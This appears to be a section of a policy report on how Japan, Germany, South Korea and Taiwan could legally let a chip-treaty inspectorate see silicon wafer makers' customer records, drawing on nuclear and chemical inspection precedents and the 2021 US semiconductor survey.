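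Japan's main power to ask companies for this data is in the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022, under which the government designates critical products and subsidises their supply. Semiconductors are on the list, and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) treats silicon wafers as one of their materials. Article 48(1) of the act, which is available in English on the government's Japanese Law Translation website, lets the minister ask any company that makes, imports or sells a product about its production, sales, purchases and stocks. The power also covers raw materials, so METI could ask a Japanese fab how many wafers it buys and stores, and compare the answer with the wafer makers' sales.

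Companies need only "endeavor to comply" with such a request, and the act sets no penalty for refusing. Officials may enter the offices of banks and other bodies that help run the subsidy scheme, but not those of an ordinary manufacturer. METI may also make requests only as far as needed to secure supplies, which is a different purpose from searching for hidden fabs.

SUMCO has a firmer duty because it accepted public money. According to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023), the ministry approved SUMCO's plan for securing wafer supplies in July 2023 and intended to contribute up to 75 billion yen. Article 48(4) lets the minister demand reports from a company with an approved plan, and refusing or lying can bring a fine of up to 300,000 yen (about €1,600). The subsidy gives METI more leverage than the fine does. But in March 2026 METI approved an amended plan in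 which SUMCO upgrades its existing plants instead of building a new one, and the maximum subsidy fell to 19.3 billion yen (about €105 million), according to Evertiq's *SUMCO shifts strategy from new fab to equipment upgrades* (2026). Demanding the name of every customer would still stretch Article 48(4), which mainly covers how the company is carrying out its plan. Shin-Etsu would have the same duty only if it had an approved plan of its own.

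Japan would find it harder to share the answers abroad than to collect them. Under Article 93, an official who "without reasonable grounds" reveals a secret learned through an Article 48(1) request faces up to two years in prison or a fine of up to a million yen. A treaty obligation might count as reasonable grounds, since under Article 90 the government must not let the act get in the way of Japan's treaties. But Article 90 does not authorize anyone to send company data abroad, and few officials would want to test the point in court.

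Parliament amended the act in June 2026. According to an outline of the changes by Japan's Cabinet Office, *経済安全保障推進法等の改正概要（サプライチェーン強靱化）について* (2026), when the supply of a critical product is at risk, ministers will be able to request information from a much wider group, including investors, banks and the companies that buy the product. One possible trigger is economic coercion by another country, so Chinese retaliation against a wafer maker could itself justify an inquiry into wafer sales. This part of the amendment takes effect by mid-December 2026. It again relies on requests and a duty to make an effort to comply.

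The debates show that Japanese politicians are cautious about compulsion. The upper house's 2022 resolution on the original act noted the argument that ministers should keep Article 48(1) reports to a minimum, according to the American Chamber of Commerce in Japan's *DRAFT Economic Security Law translation Upper House Supplementary Resolution* (2022). In June 2026 the economic security minister, Kimi Onoda, told the upper house that business should in principle be free and that regulation must go no further than necessary, according to the Japanese Cabinet Secretariat's record of the bill's passage, *経済安全保障推進法等改正法案の審議について*. The same record includes a resolution in which an upper-house committee asked for more precise supply-chain surveys. Japanese politicians therefore want better data but would prefer companies to provide it voluntarily.

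METI can act faster, and with more force, under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. In September 2024 it consulted on a duty to report certain technology deals before signing them, and the duty applied from 30 December, less than four months later. METI needed no new statute because it issued a notice under Article 55-8 of the existing act, according to CISTEC (2025), a Japanese centre for information on export controls. The notice first covered 15 manufacturing technologies, such as those for ceramic capacitors and copper foil, and METI has since added others. It applies when a Japanese company invests in a foreign company or has one make something, so it doesn't cover ordinary wafer orders.

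The same act lets the government require approval for exports where a treaty calls for it. Once Japan joined a chip treaty, METI could probably require approval for wafer exports, and each application would list the buyer and the destination. The approvals would not cover sales to fabs inside Japan or wafers that Shin-Etsu's American subsidiary makes and sells in the United States.

Japan's chemical weapons law, the *Act on Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and Control of Specific Chemicals* (Japanese Law Translation, 1995), comes much closer to what an inspectorate would need. Licensed makers of the most dangerous chemicals must keep a journal of how much they produced, who received it and how much remains in stock, and they must notify METI of each transfer to a user. International inspectors may enter a site with a METI official present and may inspect or photograph "books, documents, and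 other articles". When the treaty organisation asks a question, the minister may order companies to report what is needed to answer it. A wafer law with the same provisions would settle most of the doubts about the 2022 act.

However, only the strictest part of the chemical law deals with customers. Makers of less dangerous chemicals report how much they produce at each site, and exporters report how much they ship, but neither has to list its buyers. Wafers are harmless and sell by the million, so lawmakers would naturally put them in the lighter category, where the inspectorate would learn how many wafers each plant made but not where they went. A useful law would have to let wafer makers produce without a licence, as in the lighter category, but make them keep the customer journal that the strict category requires.

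The maximum fine for failing to keep the journal or refusing an inspection is 300,000 yen, which is trivial for a large company. A licensed chemical maker fined under the act can also lose its licence, and cannot get another for three years. A wafer maker without a licence would risk only the fine, which would weaken enforcement. A single customer's account could be worth millions of dollars a year, so a wafer law would need penalties linked to sales.

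Shin-Etsu's wafer business is very profitable. TechNews' *矽晶圓出貨強勁 信越化學「電子材料」獲利創新高* (2026) reported record quarterly profits in the company's electronic materials division, helped by strong wafer shipments. China can also hurt the company through products other than wafers. On 7 September 2026 China's commerce ministry provisionally ruled that Japanese companies were dumping dichlorosilane, a gas that fabs use to deposit thin films. Stan's *China hits Japanese chip chemical with 99.2% duty* (2026) reports that importers must pay a deposit of 99.2 percent on the gas from all Japanese exporters, including Shin-Etsu, except one joint venture, whose rate is 80.8 percent.

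The ruling had nothing to do with customer records, and it may not have been political. *China finds dumping of Japan-origin dichlorosilane imports in preliminary probe* (Global Times, 2026) reports the ministry's explanation that Chinese producers had asked for the investigation and that it followed world trade rules. But the ministry opened the case in January 2026, during a dispute between China and Japan over Taiwan. Shin-Etsu is so diversified that China could target many of its products in this way, whereas China could punish SUMCO mainly by buying fewer wafers.

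Japan would probably agree to a reporting duty if its competitors accepted the same one. It has run a similar system for chemicals for three decades, and METI already has working relations with Shin-Etsu and SUMCO. Both companies would have good reason to resist a duty that applied only to them.

### Germany

The German Trade Secrets Act of 2019, which implements the EU's trade secrets directive, permits disclosure where another law allows it, and public-law rules on handing over information take precedence over the act. Siltronic could therefore report without breaking the act if a statute required it to. German administrative law would forbid the authorities that received the data to reveal business secrets in it without authorisation, and an official who did so could face criminal charges.

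Germany currently has only narrow power to demand the data. The Foreign Trade and Payments Act lets the export control office (BAFA) and other authorities request information and documents from anyone who takes part in foreign trade, but only to check compliance with trade rules. Ordinary silicon wafers generally need no export licence unless they are going to a country under sanctions, so BAFA could investigate a suspected sale to a Russian arms maker but could hardly ask for Siltronic's whole order book.

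Ratifying a treaty would change that. The act lets the federal government impose duties by ordinance to carry out an international agreement that parliament has approved by law, and German practice already requires such a law for most important treaties. The government could then order Siltronic to report its wafer exports without a separate statute. The ordinance would still not cover sales to fabs in Dresden, because they do not cross a border.

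The EU Chips Act of 2023 lets the European Commission request information from companies in the chip supply chain after the member states, acting through the Council, have declared a semiconductor crisis. It would be hard to justify declaring a European supply crisis over a suspected hidden fab in Asia. The requests cover production capacity and disruptions, not lists of customers, and the Commission may use the answers only for the purposes of the act. A company that withholds information or gives false answers risks a fine of up to €300,000.

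Under that act, a European company that receives a request from a non-EU country for information about its chip business must tell the Commission, which can then ask for similar information. An international inspectorate is not a country, so this rule may not apply to it, but it shows that the EU expects to be involved when outsiders want this kind of data. In September 2025 the Commission opened a consultation on revising the act. A revised Chips Act could include a permanent duty to report wafer sales, which would also cover Okmetic in Finland and any other wafer plant in the EU.

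EU member states have handed most of their trade policy to the EU, so Germany might need the EU's agreement before it accepted treaty limits on wafer exports. A treaty that only required reports would raise fewer difficulties. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a somewhat encouraging precedent, because Germany joined it in its own right and carries it out through a German law. Under that law, BAFA collects declarations from chemical companies, the government passes them to the treaty organisation, and the companies must admit the organisation's inspectors. BAFA could therefore serve as the national authority for wafers with little change to how it works.

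Siltronic's plants in Singapore and the United States are the harder problem. The German parent bills many customers for wafers made there, and a German authority could obtain those invoices. But when a foreign subsidiary both makes and sells a wafer, the order and delivery papers may never enter the parent's files. German lawmakers could require the parent to collect them, since it controls its subsidiaries, but a court in Singapore might still protect a local customer's confidential information.

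Having each country collect reports from the plants on its own soil would be simpler. The United States already has a strong power to do this under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to answer surveys of the industrial base, with criminal penalties for refusal. The government could use this power on the American plants of Siltronic and its competitors. But the act also restricts releasing confidential answers, so Washington too would need clear authority to share them with an inspectorate. Singapore would have to join the treaty or sign a separate agreement, because otherwise Siltronic could serve a doubtful customer from there.

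The German government has already treated Siltronic as a matter of national security. GlobalWafers of Taiwan agreed in late 2020 to buy the company and eventually offered about €4.35 billion, but the deal lapsed when the economy ministry did not clear it by the deadline of 31 January 2022. The ministry said it had run out of time because China's competition authority had approved the takeover only in the last days before the deadline. Many observers took this for a polite refusal. If Berlin was uneasy about a Taiwanese owner, it would also want strict rules about who could read Siltronic's customer files.

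Siltronic's 2025 report describes the company as contributing to "Europe's technological sovereignty" and as the only wafer manufacturer outside Asia. Okmetic also makes wafers outside Asia, though it is much smaller and has a Chinese owner. A German minister could use the sovereignty argument for or against a reporting requirement, because a government that regards wafers as strategic has a reason to know where they go and a reason to keep that information to itself.

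Siltronic could not easily afford to lose a large customer. It went from a net profit of €67.2 million in 2024 to a net loss of €77.9 million in 2025, its net financial debt rose to €836.5 million, and it expected sales to fall again in 2026. Under a treaty, its largest customers would all be running declared fabs and would have little to hide from an inspectorate, but they would not want their information to leak to one another. If Siltronic alone had to report, they could move orders to wafer makers that did not. Reporting would cost little by comparison, because the company already keeps the records.

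Germany's exposure to China goes well beyond Siltronic. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of the chipmaker Nexperia from its Chinese owner, China stopped exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan. German carmakers, which depended on Nexperia's cheap chips, warned that production might stop. If a German economy minister considered a wafer reporting law, the car industry would raise concerns before Siltronic did.

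### South Korea

South Korea has the strictest secrecy rules of the three countries. Its trade-secret law punishes leaks abroad with up to 15 years in prison. A separate law, the Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology, covers what the government calls national core technologies. If the state helped pay to develop such a technology, a company needs the government's approval to export it. Otherwise, the company must at least notify the government first. In July 2025 South Korea raised the maximum fine for leaking a national core technology abroad to 6.5 billion won (more than $4 million).

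The core technologies include the design and manufacture of advanced memory chips. The number of wafers that SK hynix ordered last month probably doesn't count as a core technology, but a wafer specification may, because it can reveal something about the process the wafer is used in. SK Siltron would be unwise to send specifications to a foreign inspectorate without clearance. The law restricts public bodies too. They may disclose information about core technologies only if doing so would harm neither national security nor the economy, and officials must follow a set procedure before they decide.

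South Korea can already collect some of the data for its own use. A framework act on supply chains, in force since June 2024, lets ministries survey supply chains and ask companies for information so they can spot shortages early. Like the Japanese act, it is meant to keep factories supplied. The Foreign Trade Act is a better basis for a treaty. It lets the government restrict trade to meet treaty obligations on international peace and security, so the government could require a permit for each wafer export and ask who the buyer was.

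Export permits would not cover sales to the most important customers, Samsung and SK hynix, which both run large fabs in South Korea. Wang reported that the new lines at SK Siltron's plant in Gumi make wafers for advanced memory chips. AI processors need such memory, and a hidden line inside a memory fab would be one way to supply it. South Korea would therefore have to pass a law on domestic sales. It could adapt its law on chemical and biological weapons, under which companies declare their production of listed substances and admit international inspectors.

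SK Siltron's ownership affects how readily it would share its records. In December 2025 SK Inc., the holding company of SK hynix's group, chose the industrial group Doosan as preferred bidder for a 70.6 percent stake in SK Siltron. SK's ownership meant that Samsung had to buy wafers from a sister company of its main rival, and Samsung presumably insisted that SK Siltron keep its forecasts from SK hynix. An independent SK Siltron could more easily convince both chipmakers that it could keep their information confidential. A new owner would also be keen not to upset either of them, because few other companies in South Korea buy 300 mm wafers in large quantities.

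Samsung and SK hynix would greatly influence the South Korean government's decision. Chips are the country's largest export, and ministers rarely act against the wishes of both companies. The two chipmakers might accept reporting to a Korean authority more readily than direct access for foreign inspectors. They would also ask whether an inspectorate with American, Japanese and Chinese staff could keep their production plans secret from competitors.

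Samsung also makes flash memory at a fab in Xi'an, and SK hynix makes memory chips at fabs in Wuxi and Dalian, so wafers delivered to China may be for a Korean customer. These fabs give China leverage over South Korea that it lacks over Germany or Japan. China has put economic pressure on South Korea before. After South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile-defence system, Chinese authorities closed most of the Chinese stores of Lotte, the Korean group that had provided the land.

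In October 2025 China banned its companies from dealing with five American subsidiaries of Hanwha Ocean, a Korean shipbuilder, saying they had assisted a United States investigation into China's shipping industry. China suspended the ban a month later as part of a truce with Washington. A Korean wafer maker asked to report on Chinese fabs would remember that China had punished a Korean group for helping with an inquiry.

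### What a new law would have to add

The table compares the powers the three governments have now with those that ratification and a new statute could give them.

| | Japan | Germany | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting sales data now | Requests to protect supplies, mostly without penalties | Demands to check trade rules; EU requests in a declared crisis | Surveys to protect supplies |
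| Giving customer names to an inspectorate now | Doubtful, with a risk of prison for officials | No clear authority | No clear authority, and limits on core technologies |
| Possible after ratification, under existing acts | Approval for each export | Reporting of exports by ordinance | Permit for each export |
| Needs a new statute | Domestic sales, inspection of documents | The same, and records from plants abroad | The same, and clearance for specifications |

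A new statute could require only limited reporting. A hidden fab is most likely to appear in the records as a delivery to an unlisted address, so wafer makers would mainly have to report the type of wafer, the quantity, the buyer and the destination. Inspectors would not need prices or most of the specification, so companies would not have to report their most valuable secrets or much about South Korea's core technologies. Full specifications could stay at the wafer maker's office, where inspectors might read them during a visit.

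The law would also have to explicitly allow the national authority to pass the reports to the inspectorate, and state that officials who do so commit no offence. It would need to bind the inspectorate's staff to secrecy, because a Japanese or German court could not easily punish an international official for a leak. Companies would want compensation if a leak lost them a customer. The treaty would have to provide for this, since no national law can commit the inspectorate's money.

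Passing such a law need not take long. Japan's prime minister ordered work to begin on the 2026 amendment on 7 November 2025, the cabinet approved a bill on 19 March, and parliament passed it on 10 June, seven months after the order. But that bill was fairly uncontroversial and required very little of wafer makers. Germany would need time to settle its position with Brussels, and South Korea would need its two chipmakers to agree or at least stop objecting. A year or two seems realistic for all three countries if their governments want the treaty. During that time, a state planning to cheat could buy wafers without the purchases being reported.

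### Retaliation by China

In April 2026 China published two regulations that give it a clearer legal basis for retaliation. One is its first regulation devoted to supply-chain security, and the other targets what China considers other countries' improper use of their laws beyond their own borders (Steptoe, *Two Regulations, One Direction*). The supply-chain regulation lets government departments impose trade restrictions on foreign organisations that take restrictive measures against China (Mok, 2026, *State Council, Provisions on the Security of Industrial and Supply Chains*).

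Article 14 is the part that would worry wafer makers. According to the text quoted in Faegre Drinker's *China Doubles Down on Anti-Foreign Sanctions Efforts*, it allows China to investigate foreign countries and "international organizations" that discriminate against it, and also covers "assisting in the implementation" of actions that harm its supply chains. The law firm reads this as permission to retaliate against companies that comply with foreign sanctions. An inspectorate would be an international organisation, and China could regard a wafer maker that reported a Chinese fab's orders as assisting it.

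Huld (2026), in *China's New Supply Chain Security Regulations*, described foreign companies' early concern that the rules could entangle those who conduct investigations. The reach of the rules is still unclear because many provisions apply only to critical sectors, which China had not yet listed when CMS published *China Releases Key Regulations to Safeguard Industrial and Supply Chain Security*. Articles 14 and 15 can apply to foreign states, organisations and individuals.

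The risk depends mostly on whether China joins the treaty. Article 14 covers discriminatory measures that violate international law, and China could hardly apply that description to reports required by a treaty it had signed, especially as it would be asking its own wafer makers for the same reports. If China stayed outside, the three countries would be reporting Chinese companies' purchases to an inspectorate without China's consent. China would then be likely to retaliate, and the reports would be less useful because Chinese fabs could turn to domestic suppliers.

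Those suppliers are growing fast. Xi'an Eswin now makes and sells more than a million 300 mm wafers a month and is aiming for a capacity of 1.8 million, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Xi'an Eswin tops 1 million monthly 12-inch wafer sales and output* (2026). A million such wafers a month is about 1,300 million square inches a year, or roughly a tenth of worldwide shipments in 2025. Other Chinese suppliers of chip materials are also investing more in advanced products as Beijing presses for self-sufficiency, according to Chen's *China's chip material makers riding the AI boom close in on Japan* (2026).

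This growth leaves foreign wafer makers with less to lose in China each year. Chinese fabs are replacing them anyway, so protecting sales that will soon disappear is a poor reason to refuse a treaty. But a reporting duty would give those fabs another reason to switch suppliers, and the wafer makers would blame their governments for the lost orders. Shin-Etsu and the Korean chipmakers would also still have other business in China to protect.

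Each government will want the others to move first, or at least at the same time. If Japan acted alone, a customer that disliked the reports could buy from Siltronic or SK Siltron instead. The treaty could prevent this by starting the reporting duty on the same day everywhere, including in the countries where the companies have foreign plants.

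## How could inspectors reach records held in Taiwan?

The most workable route is probably an agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the inspectorate, modelled on the one that has kept international nuclear inspectors in Taiwan for more than fifty years. Taiwan cannot join most treaties because most states do not recognise it as a country, but GlobalWafers, the world's third-largest wafer maker, and TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, are based there.

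Without GlobalWafers, the records would have a large gap. Focus Taiwan (2026) put the company's 2025 sales at $1.92 billion, about a sixth of the $11.4 billion that SEMI reported for wafers worldwide. TSMC matters even more, because a chip treaty would hardly work if inspectors could not enter its fabs. Negotiators would therefore need an arrangement for Taiwan even without wafer monitoring, and access to wafer records would be a small addition to it.

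### Nuclear inspections without recognition

Taiwan's government, which calls itself the Republic of China, held China's seat at the United Nations until October 1971, when the General Assembly gave the seat to the government in Beijing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, made the same change that December. Taiwan has not been able to rejoin the IAEA. The agency's statute does not require members to belong to the UN but does call them "states", as *Add Taiwan to the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Defense One, 2020) pointed out.

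Inspections continued because they were based on an earlier agreement with the United States. In 1955 the United States agreed to supply Taiwan with nuclear equipment and material, and kept the right to check that Taiwan used them peacefully. A 1964 agreement transferred that responsibility to the IAEA. On 6 December 1971, three days before the agency's board recognised Beijing, the three parties signed a replacement, *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (IAEA, 1972), usually called INFCIRC/158.

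The agreement applies to a list of equipment, material and facilities. While an item in Taiwan is on the list, the IAEA inspects it and the United States suspends its own right to do so. If the agency's board finds that inspectors can no longer do their job, the item automatically comes off the list and the United States regains its right to inspect it. The agency may then give the United States its information about the item. Any party can leave the agreement on six months' notice, but the IAEA keeps its rights over plutonium and similar material that Taiwan has already produced from listed items.

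Some of the reporting rules closely resemble those wafer monitoring would need. Taiwan and the United States normally notify the agency within two weeks of a shipment's arrival, giving the quantity, the dates, the sender and the recipient. Taiwan must also notify the agency and wait for its acceptance before moving listed material to a facility the agency has not yet accepted. Under a wafer agreement with the same rule, a supplier could not deliver to an unlisted address until inspectors had approved it.

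The IAEA can inspect Taiwan without deciding whether it is a state. The agency took over rights that the United States already held, and it treats its dealings with the Taiwanese authorities as non-governmental. In *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (IAEA, 2025), the agency counted 191 states with inspection agreements in force and added "And Taiwan, China" in a footnote. In the next footnote, it disclaimed any opinion on the legal status of any territory.

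The United States broke off diplomatic relations with Taipei in 1979, but the Taiwan Relations Act of that year kept existing agreements in force and let the US government deal with Taiwan through a nominally private body, the American Institute in Taiwan. That institute and Taiwan's unofficial office in Washington signed a new nuclear cooperation agreement, which took effect in 2014. INFCIRC/158 covers successors to the 1955 agreement, so the inspections could continue.

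Taiwan has since accepted more than the 1971 text requires. In 1998, its nuclear regulator and the IAEA exchanged letters that extended the agency's newer and more intrusive inspection measures to Taiwan, according to the regulator's page *IAEA* (Nuclear Safety Commission, 2025). The regulator also mentions unannounced inspections. An exchange of letters doesn't require a formal treaty process, so one could later add wafer records to an agreement that at first covered only fabs.

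China rejects Taiwan's standing in principle but has tolerated IAEA inspections there. When China joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, it declared Taiwan's earlier ratification illegal and void. Yet the IAEA has kept inspecting Taiwan since China joined the agency in 1984. We can only infer Beijing's reasons. The most likely is that China does not want Taiwan to have nuclear weapons, and the inspections help prevent that with little diplomatic harm to China.

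The inspections did not stop suspicious nuclear work in Taiwan. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) collects declassified American documents on the case. In 1976 the head of the IAEA's safeguards division made discoveries in Taiwan that raised concern about secret reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used fuel. The next year an American team and an IAEA inspector detected suspicious work at Taiwan's nuclear research institute. In 1978 American experts saw signs of a secret uranium enrichment programme.

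Each time, Taiwan promised to stop only after American pressure. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo complained that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". In January 1988 the institute's deputy director disappeared with his family while on holiday. American officials soon found a hot cell, a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material, and insisted that Taiwan dismantle it and shut down its research reactor. Burr notes that the CIA had recruited agents inside the institute.

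A chip inspectorate could expect a similar division of labour, with its staff collecting the evidence and the United States doing most of the enforcing. But the United States has less leverage over Taiwan now than it did in the 1970s. Taiwan was then a dictatorship, so Chiang could give way without consulting voters, and the United States did not depend on Taiwanese factories for its most advanced chips.

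### Outside the Chemical Weapons Convention

Taiwan has no comparable arrangement for chemical weapons. According to NTI, an American research group that studies weapons of mass destruction, Taiwan cannot join the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to Surf Wiki, a copy of Wikipedia, Taiwan stated in August 2002 that it had fully complied with the convention. But the convention's inspectors do not visit Taiwan's chemical plants, so nobody outside Taiwan can confirm this.

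The difference between the nuclear and chemical cases comes more from history than from the subject matter. When Taiwan lost its seat at the IAEA, the United States already had inspection rights in Taiwan that it could transfer to the agency. When countries negotiated the chemical convention two decades later, no outside power had similar rights over Taiwan's chemical industry. A chip treaty would also start without such rights unless the United States and Taiwan created them first.

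Members of the chemical convention restrict trade in listed chemicals with non-members, partly to encourage them to join, and the WTO credits such measures with promoting wider membership. Taiwan is subject to these restrictions but cannot join to escape them. A chip treaty with the same rule would cut TSMC off from wafers and machines, so its drafters would have to treat Taiwan as a member for trade purposes even if it never signed.

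China might propose that Taiwan report through Beijing. Hong Kong and Macao already declare their chemicals through the central government, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). The passage's heading also includes Taiwan, but the text describes no arrangement there. Taiwan would almost certainly refuse, because agreeing would mean accepting Beijing's authority and giving TSMC's purchasing data to its main military threat.

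The World Trade Organization is a more favorable precedent. Taiwan joined it in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", a category that does not require statehood. China, which had joined weeks earlier, accepted this. A chip treaty could include a similar category, but only if China agreed to it during the negotiations.

### What Taiwanese law allows

Taiwan's trade-secret law resembles Japan's and would not block a report that another law required. *Trade Secrets Act* (Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2020) sets much the same conditions for protection as the EU's trade secrets directive, and a chipmaker's wafer orders would normally meet them. Leaking a secret can bring up to five years in prison, or one to ten years if the offender intends to use it abroad. As in Japan, both offences require a motive of illicit gain or harm to the owner.

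A voluntary report is riskier. Under the act, disclosing a secret by breaking a promise of confidentiality is improper, and a customer can claim damages even for negligence. Officials also must not reveal companies' secrets "without due cause". An agreement that named the inspectorate as a recipient, and a statute to carry it out, would give officials due cause.

The National Security Act sets heavier penalties. Parliament amended it in 2022 to protect secrets about "national core critical technologies". Anyone who infringes those secrets for a foreign country, or for a body that foreign countries set up or control, faces up to 12 years in prison and a fine of up to NT$100 million (about $3 million), according to *Amendments to the National Security Act and the Act Governing Relations* (Lee and Li). An international inspectorate might count as such a body, especially if China helped to run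 it.

Taiwan's list of protected technologies grew from 22 in December 2023 to 42 by February 2026 (Liao, Jen and colleagues, *Corporate M and A 2026*, 2026). It includes chipmaking at 14 nanometres and below, along with critical gases, chemicals and equipment, according to *Taiwan Lists 22 Critical Technologies to Face Strict Controls* (TrendForce, 2023). The TrendForce summary does not mention silicon wafers. Quantities and delivery addresses would probably fall outside the list, but the specification of a wafer for TSMC's newest process might be covered.

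The act is still easier to work with than South Korea's. It forbids taking secrets by improper means and disclosing them without authorisation, so TSMC could make a disclosure lawful by agreeing to it, whereas South Korea may require government approval. Jeremy Chang, a Taiwanese policy researcher quoted by the Taipei Times (2024), stressed that Taiwan's law is meant for prosecuting economic spies and is not an export control.

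Taiwanese prosecutors do use the national security law, including against suppliers. In December 2025 they indicted the Taiwanese unit of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker that supplies TSMC, according to *Taiwan Invokes National Security Law to Protect TSMC Trade Secrets* (The New York Times, 2025). If an inspectorate asked GlobalWafers for TSMC's orders, the company's lawyers would have that case in mind and would want written permission from both TSMC and the government.

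Taiwan's government already holds some of the data. Exporters file customs declarations that identify the foreign buyer, and companies report domestic sales invoices to the tax authorities. But tax officials must keep their files secret, and the government would need a new law to use them for a treaty. The Foreign Trade Act requires permits for exports of "strategic high-tech commodities", according to Focus Taiwan. Ordinary silicon wafers probably don't need a permit, though in June 2025 Taiwan added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to a list of buyers that exporters may supply only with approval. No Taiwanese law appears to let the government collect a wafer maker's whole customer list and pass it abroad.

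Taiwanese courts have a procedure that a new law could adapt. Since 2023, a judge in a civil intellectual property case has been able to appoint a neutral expert to enter a company's premises and examine its documents, even if the company is not a party to the case. The company can ask the court to restrict who sees the expert's report, according to *Taiwan's recent developments in trade secret protection*, by the patent lawyer Tony Tung-Yang Chang. A Taiwanese expert could check GlobalWafers' order books for the inspectorate in the same way, and Taiwan's government might accept this more readily than a foreign team.

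### Records in GlobalWafers' foreign plants

GlobalWafers has 18 sites in nine countries. It got many of them by buying SunEdison Semiconductor, which had plants in Missouri, Italy, Japan, South Korea and Malaysia as well as one in Taiwan. Since fabs approve wafers plant by plant, each site should have the audit files, sample orders and shipping papers for its own wafers, and the local government could require the site to hand them over.

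| Location | Main wafers | Best way to reach the records |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 300 mm, in Texas and Missouri | Defense Production Act survey; subsidy terms |
| Italy | 300 mm, at Novara | New Italian or EU law; subsidy terms |
| Japan | 300 mm and smaller | The same law as for Shin-Etsu and SUMCO |
| South Korea | 300 mm and smaller | The same law as for SK Siltron |
| Denmark, Malaysia | Smaller wafers | Little need, as advanced chips do not use them |
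| China | Smaller wafers | Only with Beijing's consent |
| Taiwan | 300 mm and smaller | Only through an arrangement with Taiwan |

The ninth country, Singapore, matters mainly for company paperwork, because SunEdison Semiconductor was incorporated there.

The American records will become more useful as production grows. GlobalWafers opened a $3.5 billion plant for 300 mm wafers in Sherman, Texas, in May 2025, and by January 2026 it was shipping small volumes (Chen and Chen, 2026, *GlobalWafers' Texas plant holds six-phase expansion potential*). Chairwoman Doris Hsu said customer approvals were taking longer there than at the Missouri plant, which makes silicon-on-insulator wafers (wafers with a buried insulating layer). GlobalWafers had built only one of the six phases that the Sherman site can hold. TSMC, for its Arizona fab, and Micron, which plans to help finance GlobalWafers' American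 operations, both want local supply.

Subsidies give governments another way to obtain records. Chen and Chen reported that GlobalWafers had received a first American subsidy payment of more than $200 million and would get the rest as it reached agreed milestones. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that the European Commission had approved a grant of up to €103 million for the Novara plant, about a quarter of its cost. Neither government could easily add a reporting duty to its existing grant, but both could make one a condition of future aid. Hsu was already discussing a second phase at Sherman with customers.

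However, a foreign plant's files cover only its own business. American investigators can usually compel a subsidiary to hand over documents it controls, but not files that only its Taiwanese parent holds. They would not be able to reach records of GlobalWafers' sales from its Taiwanese plants, including deliveries to TSMC's fabs in Taiwan and exports to customers in China, or the contracts and forecasts that headquarters negotiates for the whole group. A buyer for a hidden fab could therefore keep its purchases out of their reach by ordering from a Taiwanese plant.

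TSMC's own purchases would be easier to trace than this suggests, because it also buys from Shin-Etsu, SUMCO and Siltronic, whose head offices are in countries that could require reports. But another of its suppliers is Formosa Sumco, SUMCO's joint venture in Taiwan, so Japan would have to make SUMCO collect the joint venture's records, much as Germany would have to make Siltronic collect records from Singapore.

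### Choosing a route

Of these routes, only an agreement through the United States would cover wafers made and sold inside Taiwan. Washington and Taipei would first have to agree on American rights like those in their 1955 nuclear agreement. They could start with American chip-making machines, which Taiwanese fabs use heavily and which remain subject to American export law after delivery. A list of those machines, the fabs that contain them and the wafers that enter those fabs would closely resemble the IAEA's inventory. The inspectorate would then take over the checking, and the American rights would resume if the inspectorate had to stop.

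China could object, but it would also benefit, because inspectors at TSMC would limit the production of American AI chips, just as nuclear inspectors help keep Taiwan from building a bomb. Beijing might therefore accept a footnote and an unofficial signature, as it has at the IAEA. It would be less likely to accept an agreement that presented Taiwan as a state, or one that showed TSMC's data to the United States but not to China. Taiwan would want the right to refuse Chinese inspectors. IAEA rules already let a government object to a proposed inspector, but negotiating that right would be sensitive in a treaty that China helped to lead.

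Voluntary reporting by GlobalWafers would avoid the question of Taiwan's status. The company depends on American customers and subsidies, so it would have reason to cooperate if the American government asked. But it would need its customers' consent, and the buyers that mattered most to inspectors would withhold it. TSMC left out details of individual customers when it answered an American request for supply data in 2021. A company could also stop reporting or omit a customer without breaking any treaty, so inspectors could not rely much on a report that showed no suspicious sales.

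The foreign subsidiaries are the quickest place to start, because the United States could survey the Texas and Missouri plants under existing law while diplomats negotiated the rest. Inspectors could also compare the subsidiaries' reports with later reports from Taiwan. If a customer's orders moved from Sherman to a Taiwanese plant soon after the survey began, inspectors would have reason to ask why.

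## What happened when suppliers were asked for customer records before?

Companies have handed over totals fairly readily when governments asked, but they have rarely named their customers. The closest precedent for wafers is an American survey of the chip industry in 2021, which TSMC answered without identifying its customers. UN inspectors used a supplier's sales papers, which another government had given them, to help expose Iraq's biological weapons programme. Nuclear and chemical inspectors regularly receive trade data through national authorities, but exporters' and importers' figures for chemicals disagree for about 70 percent of the larger transfers.

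### The American request of 2021

In 2021 a worldwide chip shortage was halting car production, and the American government wanted to know where supply was stuck. On 24 September the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that also runs export controls, published a questionnaire for the whole industry and gave companies 45 days to reply. The bureau's *Notice of Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply* (2021) asked sellers to identify the products with the largest order backlogs and to give, for each product, the past month's sales, the place of manufacture, and the top three customers with each customer's share of sales.

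The bureau invited foreign companies and suppliers of materials to answer, so the request covered wafer makers. Companies could keep business secrets out of the public file by submitting confidential and public versions of their answers and citing a legal ground for the secrecy. The bureau also accepted anonymous comments.

Shepardson (2022) reported in *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices* that some Asian companies and governments had expressed concern about the request. South Korea's trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, raised the issue with his American counterpart in October 2021 because the questions were broad and touched on trade secrets. In November, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the heads of TSMC, Samsung and SK had all promised her complete data.

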